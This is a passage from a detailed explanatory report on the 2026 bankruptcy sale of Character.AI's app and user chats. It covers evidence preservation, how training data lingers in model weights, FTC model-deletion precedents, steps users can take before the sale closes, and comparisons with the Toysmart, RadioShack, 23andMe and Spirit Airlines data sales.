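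Deletion could destroy evidence, however. In American courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must preserve records likely to matter in it. If the party destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records would have hurt that party's case, or can rule against the party. Character Technologies is already a defendant in several cases, and most of the states objecting to the sale have investigated it.

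The chats are the central evidence in cases of this kind. They record what the character told a child who mentioned suicide, and the risk score stored with them may show whether the company noticed. Kentucky's suit also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits only against the company, so the case against the founders can continue, and both sides will need the records.

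A court can usually limit this duty to relevant records. In a suit over one child's death, that might mean one account and some internal documents. But Kentucky alleges a pattern of harm to children across the state, and other states could bring similar cases, so the company can't easily rule out any child's account as irrelevant. The two aims also clashed in May 2025, when a federal judge in a copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. The order stayed in force until that September.

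The usual compromise is to restrict access to the records. An independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy that nobody may open without the judge's permission, and destroy it when the last case ends. The estate could delete its working copies once the custodian confirmed receipt. Text takes up little space, so the main expense would be paying someone to control access. On December 2, the company did not announce such a plan or mention any duty to preserve evidence.

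After the sale closes, chats from minors misclassified as adults will be on the buyer's servers. Sale contracts often let the seller consult old records for lawsuits, but the buyer can ordinarily delete data it no longer wants, which could include evidence. Families who may sue over an account with a false adult age have the most reason to ask for a preservation order that also covers the buyer.

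### How chats remain in AI models

The buyer is due to receive all the company's AI models. Excluding the under-18 accounts does not change those models, because they were trained before anyone proposed the exclusion.

During training, a language model predicts the next word in a text, and software slightly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next word more likely. This process repeats an enormous number of times. The finished model doesn't store conversations as files, but some passages can influence the weights so strongly that the model will reproduce them when someone types the right opening. Researchers have recovered real names, phone numbers and email addresses from language models this way.

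According to Jones, Character.AI acknowledges in its training disclosure that the data may include personal information. Martisiute's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* reports that the company says it takes steps to remove personal information first. Some can remain, because software finds phone numbers easily but has more trouble recognizing that a story about a swimming coach and a small-town school identifies the girl who wrote it.

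AI developers commonly train their models on users' chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appeared to do this by default. Character.AI differs from these developers mainly in what its users wrote and how many of them were children.

Deleting an account removes rows from a database but doesn't change the model's weights, which are stored in a separate file. To remove one person's influence with certainty, a developer has to go back to a version of the model that had not been trained on that person's chats and retrain it without them. Developers can use cheaper techniques to try to make a model "unlearn" particular material, but it is difficult to prove that these have worked. A filter can stop a model from printing a phone number without removing the number from the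 weights.

For most people, the risk of exposure this way is probably small, because a model tends to retain little of a conversation that appears only once among billions of lines. The risk is higher for text that appears repeatedly, such as a description of themselves that someone pasted into every new chat. A thief would also learn far more from the archive than from the models.

The stronger objection is that if the company had no right to use a 12-year-old's chats, it still gained a better model by using them, even if no one can extract a sentence of them. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Jones raises the case of Sewell Setzer III, whose family's lawsuit ended in October 2026 after a settlement. It is still not known whether the company trained on his chats or kept them in its training data.

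### What model deletion has required

Regulators have a remedy called model deletion, which requires a company to destroy AI models that it built on improperly obtained data. It is also called "algorithmic disgorgement", the term the Consumer Federation of America used in the letter to the judge that Rijo describes. Disgorgement is the legal term for giving up gains from wrongdoing.

The attorneys general cited past Federal Trade Commission cases in their objection, and Jones discusses two of them. The first concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The commission accused it of using customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to destroy the biometric data from the app and the models and algorithms it had built with that data.

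The second case is closer to Character.AI's. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo. The commission alleged that WW collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission, and that it let some who had signed up as 13 or older stay on the app after they corrected their birth dates. In the 2022 settlement, WW agreed to destroy specified children's data and any model built with personal information it had collected from under-13s through Kurbo.

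Both orders covered models that the companies had built even partly with the data in question. Under that standard, if Character.AI trained on a general pool of chats that included some from under-13s without parental permission, every model trained on that pool might have to be deleted. Supporters of such a rule would say that a company could otherwise use children's data, delete the originals and keep the profit. The argument against it is that a tiny share of the training data could force the deletion of a model that millions of adults use and that creditors, including bereaved families, are counting on for repayment.

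Replacing models trained on minors' chats may take less work than it first appears. Where the company adapted an open-weight model, Smirks and Pangs could discard the adapted version, download the original again and repeat the adaptation without minors' chats. This would take much less engineering and computing time than building a model from scratch. Smirks and Pangs would also need to know which chats came from minors, which is uncertain because some users gave false ages.

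The company says it keeps records of each model's training data. Those records should show whether the problem affects every model or only a few, but neither the company nor the states have announced what is in them.

The two settlements are limited as precedents because both companies agreed to the terms, still controlled their own models and had no buyer for them. The states proposed a remedy milder than deletion when they asked Judge Shannon to exclude models trained on the disputed data from the sale, since those models would still exist and experts could still examine them. After closing, Kentucky could win an order against Character Technologies when the company no longer had any models to delete. Smirks and Pangs would argue that it had bought them free and clear. The commission could try to hold the buyer responsible for its own continued use of the models, but neither settlement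 tested that theory.

European users may have another route. Jones notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has warned that models can retain personal data and has said that deleting a model is a possible remedy for unlawful use.

### What users can do before closing

Users can still act after the hearing, until the sale closes. Anyone who wants to keep their chats should allow time for the export. Pritchard (2026) warned in *Character.AI's Bankruptcy Sale Covers 21 Million Accounts' Chats* that an export requested on December 2 would arrive only after the hearing. That suggests a wait of about a week or more, so a request made in the last days of December may come too late. It is safest to wait for the file and check that it opens before deleting the account, because deletion could cancel an unfinished export.

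An older guide from Digital Trends explains how to export data and delete an account. The user selects their name at the bottom of the home page, then Settings and Account. The export option is on the Account page, and account deletion is under "Manage account & Data". The menus may have moved since. People who can't log in can contact the company by email or through its support site.

| Step | What it should do | What it does not do |
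|---|---|---|
| Export | Gives the user a copy | Removes nothing from the company's servers |
| Delete the account | Keeps the account and chats out of the transfer, if the company finishes in time | Does not change trained models or remove characters the user shared, and may not erase copies kept as evidence |
| Opt out of training | Stops the use of new chats for training | Does not cover old chats, and may not be available outside the UK and the European Economic Area |
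| Opt out of targeted advertising | Limits some uses of data, where local law provides the right | Does not stop the transfer |

The opt-out from training is the least useful of these, and it doesn't help Americans who have stopped using the app. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, the company documents the opt-out only for accounts in the UK and the European Economic Area, and it applies only to new content. The company may still use the chats of people who opt out to improve the service in other ways.

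Deletion does much more, but its timing is uncertain. Under most state privacy laws, a company has 45 days to answer a formal deletion request, so it could lawfully answer one sent on December 6 as late as January 20, after the expected closing. The delete button in the app is probably faster. The company did not say in its December announcement how quickly it purges deleted accounts or whether it would remove those awaiting deletion before handing over the archive. Keeping the deletion confirmation would help a user make a complaint if the chats later turned up with the new owner.

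If a child signed up with a false birth year, a parent can tell the company the child's real age in writing. This should move the account into the group that isn't transferred to the buyer, and would make it hard for anyone to claim later that they didn't know the child's age. Deleting the account is a surer way to keep the chats from the buyer. But a family considering a lawsuit should save a complete copy and speak to a lawyer before deleting anything, because the duty to preserve evidence applies to them too.

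## How other bankruptcy courts handled sales of customer data

Judge Shannon handled a similar dispute in 2015, when he approved a settlement under which the electronics chain RadioShack destroyed most of its customer data instead of selling it. The bankruptcies of Toysmart, the DNA-testing company 23andMe and Spirit Airlines are also relevant to Character.AI's chats. Toysmart was an online toy shop whose failure in 2000 led Congress to change the law. Of the four cases, only 23andMe's produced a detailed ruling on whether a company could sell personal data over the states' objections.

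### Toysmart and the qualified buyer

Toysmart announced in May 2000 that it was closing and then advertised its customer database in the Wall Street Journal. The database held the names, addresses, billing details and shopping preferences of about 250,000 customers, as well as family profiles with children's names and birth dates. Since September 1999, Toysmart's privacy policy had promised that customers' information "is never shared with a third party".

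The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, sued on July 10 to stop the sale and settled with Toysmart eleven days later. Under the settlement:

- Toysmart could sell the list only as part of a package with the whole website.
- The buyer had to be in a related market and take over Toysmart's obligations to its customers.
- The buyer had to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and get customers' consent before putting their old data to new uses.
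- Toysmart had to destroy the list if the court did not approve a sale or a reorganization within a year.
- Toysmart had to destroy at once any data it had collected from children under 13 in breach of federal law.

A buyer who met these terms was a "qualified buyer". The rationale was that customers lose little if their data moves from one family shop to another that keeps the same promises. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. One dissenter, Orson Swindle, wrote that "'never' really means never". The other, Sheila Anthony, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* that the deal put business concerns ahead of consumer privacy. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) points out that customers would have had neither notice of the sale nor a chance to block it.

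Texas objected in the bankruptcy court, and more than 40 other states joined the challenge. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Texas Attorney General Privacy Is Not for Sale*, the states proposed emailing every customer and transferring only the data of those who agreed.

Judge Carol Kenner adopted neither plan. In August she refused to approve the FTC settlement, calling it premature because Toysmart had no buyer. She had already said she would have been inclined to forbid the sale of the list if Toysmart had not withdrawn it, according to the E-Commerce Times' *Toysmart Will Not Sell Customer Names... For Now*.

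In January 2001, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60 percent of Toysmart agreed to pay $50,000, or 20 cents per customer, to have Toysmart's customer list destroyed. InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* reports that another company had offered more than $100,000 for the list. The creditors, who said Toysmart owed them about $25 million, accepted the smaller sum to avoid a long fight with the FTC and the states.

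Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that Judge Kenner ordered Toysmart's lawyers to keep the list until the company had settled all claims, then destroy it and confirm this to the court in a sworn statement. She did not let Disney hold the list even briefly. The same approach could work for the under-18 chats that stay with Character Technologies' estate.

Nobody bought the list on the FTC's terms, but Baxter (2019), in *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy*, calls those terms a template for later sales that would break a privacy policy. Baxter is a lawyer who served as privacy ombudsman in two bankruptcies, including that of the bookseller Borders. If the buyer is in substantially the same business as the seller, notifying customers, often by direct email, and letting them opt out is usually enough. If the buyer is in a different business, the judge may still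 approve the sale, but only for the data of customers who opt in.

Smirks and Pangs had no business before this deal, but its plan to run the same app would probably satisfy the test. The deal fits the rest of the template less well, because the buyer's November contract did not bind it to the old privacy policy and Character Technologies planned to notify users through its blog and app.

### How Toysmart changed bankruptcy law

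Two days after the FTC sued Toysmart, Senators Patrick Leahy and Robert Torricelli introduced a bill to close what they called "the Toysmart loophole". The bill would have barred any sale that violated the privacy policy in effect when the company collected the data, according to *New Senate Bill Would Enforce Privacy Policies Of Firms In Bankruptcy* (2000), from Leahy's office.

Leahy later worked with Senator Orrin Hatch on a softer version, which created the consumer privacy ombudsman. In a July 2001 speech printed in the Congressional Record (2001), Leahy described a failed website that owned outdated computers, scuffed desks and a list of its visitors, including children. A judge was supposed to get creditors the best return, but the list was valuable only because the site had promised its visitors privacy. Congress enacted the Leahy-Hatch provisions in 2005 as part of a broad bankruptcy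 reform.

The 2005 law refers to the policy in effect on the day the bankruptcy begins, not the day the company collected the data. For someone who joined Character.AI in 2023, the 2000 bill would have applied the 2023 policy. Under the most natural reading of the 2005 law, the July 2026 policy applies instead, so a company could loosen its promises shortly before filing.

Baxter argues instead that an old policy is still "in effect" for customers who gave their data under it and never agreed to a change. The FTC also expects companies to get consent before they apply major policy changes to data they already hold. On this view, different policies could govern different parts of one database, and the earlier Character.AI policies that the U.S. Trustee requested could determine which chats the company may sell. The judge in the 23andMe case rejected this reading.

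### RadioShack's settlement with the states

RadioShack filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in February 2015. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2015), it had 117 million customer records, with up to 170 fields of information about each customer. Thirty-eight states opposed the sale of this data. Apple and AT&T also objected, arguing that RadioShack had agreed never to sell data about their customers.

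Elise Frejka, the privacy ombudsman, had more time than Lucy Thomson has had in the Character.AI case. Frejka was appointed on March 12, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, ten weeks before the judge approved the final deal. Thomson was appointed 19 days before the December 7 hearing.

RadioShack withdrew the customer data from an auction of its assets in March, then offered it again with the brand. The buyer was General Wireless, a subsidiary of RadioShack's largest shareholder, an investment firm. CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data* reports that the FTC wrote to Frejka with conditions very similar to the Toysmart terms. The commission said its concerns "would be greatly diminished" if the buyer met those conditions. RadioShack and the states then reached a settlement through mediation.

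The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Agreement will Protect Consumer Data in RadioShack Bankruptcy Sale* (2015) sets out the main terms of the agreement. The buyer, General Wireless, got no payment card numbers, Social Security numbers, telephone numbers or birth dates. Of RadioShack's 8.5 million email addresses, it could keep only those of customers who had asked for product information in the previous two years. It could not sell the data or share it with anyone, including Sprint, its partner in the new stores. RadioShack had to destroy most of the remaining customer data.

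Customers could also opt out before their details were transferred, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum Announces Agreement to Protect Consumer Privacy in RadioShack Case* (2015). The Texas Attorney General said General Wireless would remain bound by RadioShack's existing privacy policy.

Zeman's *RadioShack Finalizes Sale of Name and Customer Data* (2015) reports that the brand and the data sold for $26.2 million and that the buyer received only seven of the 170 data fields. It also reports that the sale included 67 million names and email addresses, which cannot be right if RadioShack had only 8.5 million email addresses. The West Virginia Record's *AG announces Radio Shack privacy settlement* more plausibly describes the 67 million as purchase records without names or contact details.

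Judge Shannon approved the settlement on May 20, 2015. He did not have to decide whether RadioShack's privacy policy or state law prohibited the original sale, so his approval is weak evidence of how he would rule on a disputed sale. But he has seen a buyer accept strict limits on customer data and still complete its purchase.

The ban on resale soon became relevant because General Wireless itself filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. The November contract with Smirks and Pangs had no such ban.

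The two-year cutoff would also make a large difference at Character.AI. If the company transferred only accounts used in the past two years, it would probably not sell the chats of a user like the imaginary Ruth, who stopped visiting in 2024.

### 23andMe and the demand for each customer's consent

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, after hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million of its customers in 2023. It had around 13 million customers by the sale hearing. It held their DNA results, saliva samples, contact details and, in many cases, answers to health surveys. More than 80 percent had agreed to take part in medical research.

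The drug company Regeneron won the auction for 23andMe in May with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy 23andMe, then offered $305 million and won a final round on June 13. Its offer was about $23 per customer for the whole business, compared with a little over a dollar in cash per US account for Character.AI.

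On June 9, 2025, a coalition of states filed *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets*. They wrote that they were "not objectively opposed to any sale", but that 23andMe first had to get express, informed consent from each customer. They argued that bankruptcy gives a company no more rights over its property than it had before, and that several states' genetic privacy laws barred 23andMe from transferring DNA data without consent. Accepting the terms of service at sign-up did not count as consent under those laws.

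The states also argued that a right to delete was not enough, because many customers did not know about the auction or that they could delete their data, and a later owner could abolish the right. Nobody can change their DNA after a leak, and DNA also reveals information about relatives who never used the service.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale at first. Many then settled or stopped actively opposing it, leaving California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah as the remaining opponents.

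The privacy ombudsman was Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Richards could not say with certainty whether the sale complied with 23andMe's privacy policies, partly because he counted promises elsewhere on the company's website as part of them. He also could not conclude that the sale was lawful under the state genetic privacy laws. He proposed three ways to protect customers, starting with the strongest:

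1. 23andMe gets each customer's express consent before transferring their data.
2. The buyer takes control of the data but cannot use it until the customer consents.
3. 23andMe gives each customer actual notice of the sale and explains how to delete their data.

Richards also wanted the buyer to promise never to use the data against customers' best interests. He suggested deleting the accounts of people who had not logged in for years and did not answer emails.

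### The opinion of June 27, 2025

Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale to TTAM after a two-day hearing and explained why in *In re 23andMe Holding Co.*

Walsh held that the relevant privacy policy is the formal one in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing. That part of the law mainly serves to settle whether the case needs an ombudsman, which a judge has to decide quickly. He thought it unlikely that Congress wanted the parties to examine years of old policies and web pages first.

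Every version of 23andMe's main policy since 2007 had warned that customers' information might be part of a sale of the company's assets. The company added the word "bankruptcy" only in 2022, but Walsh thought this made no real difference, because a sale in bankruptcy is still a sale of assets.

The same reading would probably help Character Technologies, whose policy also had a clause on business transfers when it filed.

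Walsh's treatment of promises not to sell data is harder to apply to Character.AI. A 23andMe notice for Californians once said in bold type that the company did not sell personal information. 23andMe removed that sentence in 2022, so it was not in force at the filing. The states quote a similar sentence from Character.AI's policy. If it was still there on October 12, 2026, Character Technologies can't argue that the promise had already been removed. It could point out that some older versions of 23andMe's main policy contained both a promise not to sell and a clause on asset sales, and that Walsh thought even the older versions allowed the deal.

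23andMe and TTAM argued that state restrictions on transferring customer data do not apply to a sale that fits the company's privacy policy, because Section 363(b)(1) mentions other laws only in the part about sales that break the policy.

Walsh rejected the companies' theory. Under it, a business with no privacy policy would have to obey state law, while one with a loosely worded policy could ignore it. A state would not even be able to stop a bankrupt company from selling customer records to a convicted identity thief.

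This part of the opinion helps the attorneys general in the Character.AI case because they can lose the argument about the privacy policy and still win on state law. Judge Shannon does not have to follow a Missouri bankruptcy judge. But the federal appeals court that covers Delaware took a similar approach in 1997, when it held that a bankruptcy trustee could not sell a type of legal claim that could not be transferred under state law.

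**The transfer to a subsidiary.** Walsh held that the state genetic privacy laws applied, but found that the deal's structure kept it from breaking them. 23andMe would first move its business, including the DNA data, into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM.

The laws required consent for a transfer to another "person" or, in California, to a "third party". Walsh accepted that moving the data to the subsidiary was a transfer, but held that a company's own subsidiary was not the kind of recipient these laws covered. Otherwise, a company might need every customer's consent just to reorganize its departments. Selling the subsidiary did not require consent either, because the laws did not regulate who owned a testing company.

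The states objected that the result was the same as a direct sale to TTAM, which would probably have required consent. The complaint is fair, since a customer who did not want Wojcicki's nonprofit to control their DNA data would hardly care whether the transfer took one step or several. Walsh acknowledged the argument was not preposterous, but thought he had to apply the laws the states had actually passed.

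**Why the judge did not require consent.** Walsh also considered whether to require each customer's consent even though the law did not, as Richards had recommended. He gave three reasons for refusing:

- Customers would be dealing with the same business, employees and privacy policy as before, so the sale would have little effect on their privacy.
- TTAM might refuse to close at the agreed price. Its contract included assurances that no court had materially restricted the transfer or use of the data.
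- 23andMe could avoid the consent requirement by giving TTAM ownership through a Chapter 11 plan, a formal reorganization on which creditors vote. The data would never leave the company, and the change would cost perhaps $20 million.

Walsh therefore expected that requiring consent would cost creditors money and that customers would still not be asked for it. He also declined to impose the duty to act in customers' best interests, because he could not create a body to interpret and enforce it.

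Richards' experience gives some support to *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts*, the first comprehensive empirical study of privacy ombudsmen. Its author, the law professor Christopher Bradley, concludes that the system creates a "myth of oversight" to reassure the public, as quoted by the law firm White and Williams. This seems a little harsh on the 23andMe case, since Walsh discussed the main recommendations at length and TTAM's own concessions had made some of the others unnecessary.

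**What the buyer accepted.** TTAM agreed to:

- keep the privacy policy that was in force when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy;
- let customers delete their data and opt out of research in perpetuity;
- obey applicable privacy laws even where nonprofits are exempt;
- accept limits on future mergers, asset sales and bankruptcy deals;
- keep personal information from insurance companies;
- set up an independent privacy advisory board within 90 days;
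- pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring;
- offer jobs to all of 23andMe's employees.

23andMe had begun notifying current and former customers on June 11 that their information might be transferred. It and TTAM also agreed to email current customers at least two days before the sale closed about their right to delete their data. About 1.9 million people, roughly one in eight customers, had already deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy. Widespread publicity and direct notice can lead customers to delete a substantial amount of data before a sale, even when the sale doesn't require their consent, although most customers still do nothing.

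Walsh delayed the closing until July 7 so the states could ask a higher court to intervene. The sale closed later that month, and the remaining customers' DNA data went to the new owner.

Walsh did not rule on whether the sale was deceptive, because the states had not pursued the objection. The attorneys general in the Character.AI case have raised that objection.

### Spirit Airlines and de-identified data

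Spirit Airlines filed for bankruptcy in August 2025. A year later, it auctioned its internal records, and on August 14, 2026, it chose Google's $10 million bid. Mercor, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, was the backup bidder at $7.5 million. Objections were due three days after the auction, and Judge Sean Lane was to consider the sale on August 19.

According to court filings described by PPC Land (2026), the contents include 100 million emails, 500 million records from the workplace chat program Teams, about 30 million lines of code and personnel records on 175,658 employees, some dating from 1986. Spirit Airlines withheld the material that most resembles Character.AI's archive: its 97.5 million customer profiles, nearly 16 million customer service chats and about 31 million recorded calls.

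Even so, the sale includes revenue data with 190 million passenger booking records. Before Google receives anything, an outside firm acceptable to Google must remove or alter details that could identify a consumer. The firm must then certify that the result meets the standard in California's privacy law and, for health data, a federal standard. Google pays for this work and promises not to try to identify anyone. It may pass the data on if the recipient makes the same promise.

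The contract also requires the firm to preserve the links between records. For example, one traveler's bookings could stay together under a code number. These links make the data more useful for training AI, but they also make the traveler easier to identify, since few people take exactly the same series of flights.

Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer, pointed out that Google was opposing orders to share search data with its competitors by arguing that truly anonymizing the data was nearly impossible. PPC Land also notes that the protections are written for consumers and may not cover employees. A Spirit flight attendant who emailed a manager about an illness might have less protection than a passenger who bought a ticket.

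The contract still lets Spirit Airlines separately sell its customer list, including each traveler's yearly spending, to other travel and hospitality companies.

### How the cases compare with Character.AI

| Case | Sensitivity | Minors | Privacy policy | Buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toysmart | Moderate: contact details, shopping habits, family profiles | Included children's names and birth dates | Promised never to share data | Disney subsidiary, which paid for destruction | List destroyed |
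| RadioShack | Mixed: purchases and contact details, some financial identifiers | No separate terms announced | Objectors said the company had promised not to sell | Subsidiary of the largest shareholder, continuing the business | Most data destroyed, limited contact details sold |
| 23andMe | Very high: DNA and health information | Not discussed in the ruling | Allowed transfer in a sale of assets | Nonprofit led by the co-founder | Data transferred, with added protections |
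| Spirit Airlines | High for employees, lower for passengers if de-identification works | No separate terms announced | Customer profiles excluded | Google, an AI developer | Google chosen, approval hearing set for August 19, 2026 |
| Character.AI | Very high: private conversations, some about sex or suicide | Recognized under-18 accounts excluded, others may remain | Has a business-transfer clause, but states cite a promise not to sell | New company owned by a venture fund | Undecided as of December 6, 2026 |

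Toysmart had made an absolute promise and had stopped trading, so its customers lost nothing when the list was destroyed. Many Character.AI users want to keep their chats, and the company's policy is less strict. Toysmart is a closer comparison for the under-18 accounts that stay with the estate.

Sensitive details are harder to separate from Character.AI's chats than from RadioShack's customer records. RadioShack could delete a customer's birth date and still sell to that person. RadioShack also reached a settlement with the states, while Character Technologies and the attorneys general had not announced one by December 6.

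The 23andMe ruling is the best precedent for Character Technologies, but it depended heavily on continuity between 23andMe and its buyer. TTAM had 23andMe's co-founder, offered jobs to the whole staff and accepted written limits on what it could do with the data. Character.AI has already lost most of its staff to Disney, and its buyer accepted no such limits in the November contract, so Walsh's view that the 23andMe sale would change little for customers is hard to apply here. The ruling also weakens the attorneys general's position, because the states in that case lost even though they had laws that specifically required consent to transfer DNA data.

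Spirit could offer de-identified records because Google did not need to return each email to the person who wrote it. Smirks and Pangs has to know which chats belong to which user to run the app, but it does not need names to train AI models. Terms like Spirit's might therefore suit training models on old chats if someone could reliably remove the identifying details, though the attorneys general argued in October that nobody could.

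## The sale hearing of December 7 and 8, 2026 and what the judge can order

As of December 6, 2026, the day before the hearing was due to open, Judge Shannon had not ruled on the sale of the Character.AI app and its chats. The attorneys general had not announced a settlement or withdrawn their objection, and The News International described state regulators as still pushing back after the auction. The press had not reported any findings from Lucy Thomson, the privacy ombudsman, though she may have filed some with the court.

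The judge will probably approve the sale and write some privacy duties into the sale order. Character Technologies has the better argument about what its privacy policy allows, so a flat refusal would be surprising. But with a backup bidder available and 42 attorneys general objecting, the judge has little reason to sign the buyer's preferred order unchanged.

### The ombudsman's report and the proposed orders

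Section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code lists what an ombudsman's report may cover: the privacy policy, the privacy consumers would gain or lose, other ways the sale would help or harm them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The alternatives are probably the most useful part, because the judge can copy them into the order.

In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman's report ran to more than 200 pages. Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that it came out on June 11, while Regeneron and TTAM were still competing for the company. The court then authorized a new round of bidding before holding the sale hearing, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*, so both bidders could read what the ombudsman wanted before making their final offers.

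Smirks and Pangs and Immersive may not have had that chance. If Thomson's recommendations arrived after December 1, both set their prices without them, and the winner could fairly complain that a strict condition changed the deal. That complaint would be limited, though, because both companies knew an ombudsman was reviewing the sale, and a bidder who assumed there would be no conditions was taking a risk.

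The judge has two sales to consider, the Disney license and the app. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* describes the company's proposed order for the license, which would approve a "single, interrelated, and integrated transaction" made up of the license and the services agreement that Disney and the company signed on September 18. A creditor who later challenged one part would probably be told that the court had approved all of it. Because Disney is not buying any chats, the judge could sign that order and take longer to decide on the app.

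The proposed order for the app will presumably contain what the buyer's November contract requires: a transfer without further consent, protection from claims over past chats, and no duties that the buyer hasn't accepted.

The states can also raise a new question at the hearing about how the company decides who is under 18. The notice allows late objections to changes in a stalking horse's contract, and leaving out under-18 accounts is such a change. A sworn answer would be stronger evidence than anything in the December 2 announcement.

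### Whether the sale fits the privacy policy

Under section 363(b)(1), the judge must first decide whether the sale is consistent with the privacy policy in force on October 12. The company will probably win this point, because the policy's "Business Transfers" clause deals specifically with a sale of the business and the 23andMe judge read similar wording in favor of a sale.

If Judge Shannon agrees with the 23andMe judge that only the policy on the filing date counts, the older policies that the U.S. Trustee requested in October will matter little for this question. They could still be relevant to whether the company deceived people who signed up under different terms.

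A judge who finds that the sale fits the policy can also find that it would be acceptable even if it didn't. Judges often give a second ground like this because an appeals court must then reject both to reverse the ruling. Judge Shannon would need little extra procedure to make the second finding, since an ombudsman is already in place and a hearing is scheduled.

### The facts of the sale and other laws

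If the sale does not fit the policy, the judge has to consider the sale's facts, circumstances and conditions, and can approve it only if nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

That wording puts the burden on the states in an area where the law is often vague. Bradley writes in a study of ombudsmen's reports in bankruptcy cases that the law on businesses' use of consumer data "remains unsettled and unclear". This uncertainty helps the company, because an ombudsman who can't say whether a sale is lawful, as happened in the 23andMe case, has not shown that it is unlawful.

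Most general state privacy laws follow a model from Virginia and do not count a transfer in bankruptcy as a "sale" if the recipient takes control of the business. California's law has a similar exemption. These exemptions weaken the states' claim that their laws forbid the company to sell personal information.

The states may have a better argument under the consent requirements in the same laws. Most of these laws require consent before a company processes sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis or someone's sexual orientation, and "processing" generally includes disclosing the data. Colorado and Connecticut, which both signed the objection, do not treat agreement to general terms of use as consent. The states could argue that the company never got valid consent to hand over a conversation about someone's bipolar disorder. The company would probably answer that users volunteered the information,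 and that moving it with the app lets them keep using a service they asked for. That answer is reasonable for active users but less convincing for people who left in 2023.

The phrase "facts, circumstances, and conditions" gives the judge more freedom than the question of legality does. He can consider that the buyer is three weeks old, that most of the staff have left, and that the chats are unusually intimate. In favor of the sale, he can consider that many users want to keep their stories and creditors want to be paid. These facts alone probably won't decide whether the sale is lawful, but they give him good reasons to attach conditions.

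### Freeing the buyer from past claims

Section 363(f) lets a company sell property free of "any interest in such property" if the sale meets one of five conditions, such as that the holder of the interest could be made to accept money instead. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware reads "interest" broadly. In 2003 it held that American Airlines had bought the assets of Trans World Airlines free of employees' discrimination claims and of travel vouchers flight attendants had received in a settlement.

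Under that precedent, the judge can probably free Smirks and Pangs from most lawsuits over what Character.AI's chatbots did before closing. People who never got proper notice of the sale, including many of the app's users, have the best chance of not being bound by the order.

What would happen to requests users have already made is less clear. Suppose someone asks the company on December 20 to delete their account, and the company hasn't done it before the sale closes. Smirks and Pangs could argue that the request was a claim on the old company, like the flight attendants' vouchers, and that the order canceled it. The argument seems weak where state law lets the person ask the new owner again, but some users live in states without such a law, and others would wrongly assume that their data had already been deleted.

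The judge could settle this by adding one sentence to the order that requires the buyer to complete pending deletions and honor existing opt-outs. This requirement would cost very little, and a buyer that intends to keep the app's "high safety and privacy standards", as the company announced on December 2, would have trouble explaining why it refused.

### Good faith

The judge must also decide whether Smirks and Pangs is buying in good faith. To decide this, courts look for fraud, collusion with the seller or other bidders, and attempts to take grossly unfair advantage of other bidders. A buyer that plans to train AI on every chat can still be acting in good faith if it competed fairly for the company.

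The leading case on good faith in Delaware's appeals circuit involved Abbotts Dairies, a Philadelphia dairy company. In 1986 the appeals court refused to assume good faith in a hurried sale, partly because the buyer had offered the dairy's chief executive a lucrative job. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine whether the two had colluded.

The Illinois Attorney General and the other objectors have pointed to a smaller version of the same problem, the guaranteed job for Character.AI's top lawyer. The judge could ask when the job first came up and whether the lawyer had any part in choosing the bidder.

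The auction makes collusion harder to believe. A favored insider would hope to buy the app at the opening price, but Smirks and Pangs had to bid far above it to beat a rival. The buyer has also disclosed its backer. Unless a witness says something unexpected, the judge will probably find that the buyer acted in good faith.

### The possible orders

Judge Shannon has more choices than approving or refusing the deal, and he can combine several of those below.

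| Order | What happens to adults' chats | Likely response of Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval as proposed | They move around December 31 without new limits | It closes |
| Approval with privacy duties | They move, with rules on matters such as resale, training and deletion | It probably closes if the duties match its public statements, and may resist a ban on training |
| Direct notice and time to delete | They move unless the user acts first | It probably closes |
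| Opt-in consent | They move only if the user agrees | It may ask for a lower price or leave |
| Removal of some data | The excluded chats stay with the estate | It depends on how much the judge removes |
| Postponement | They stay with the estate for now | It may be able to leave after December 31 |
| Refusal | They stay with the estate until another sale or a shutdown | The deal ends |

The buyer can walk away from an order that imposes privacy duties it has not accepted, so in practice the lawyers will negotiate. Objectors and companies often settle such points just before a hearing or during a break, then give the judge a revised order. The states don't all have to agree. In the 23andMe case, many of them reached their own arrangements with the company and the buyer, and the opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refers to conditions that varied from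 state to state.

A duty to follow the existing privacy policy would be the easiest to agree on, because Smirks and Pangs has more or less promised this in public. A limit on resale would cost its investors more, since they will eventually want to sell. The judge could allow the company to sell the whole business to a buyer that accepts the same duties, but forbid it from selling the chats separately.

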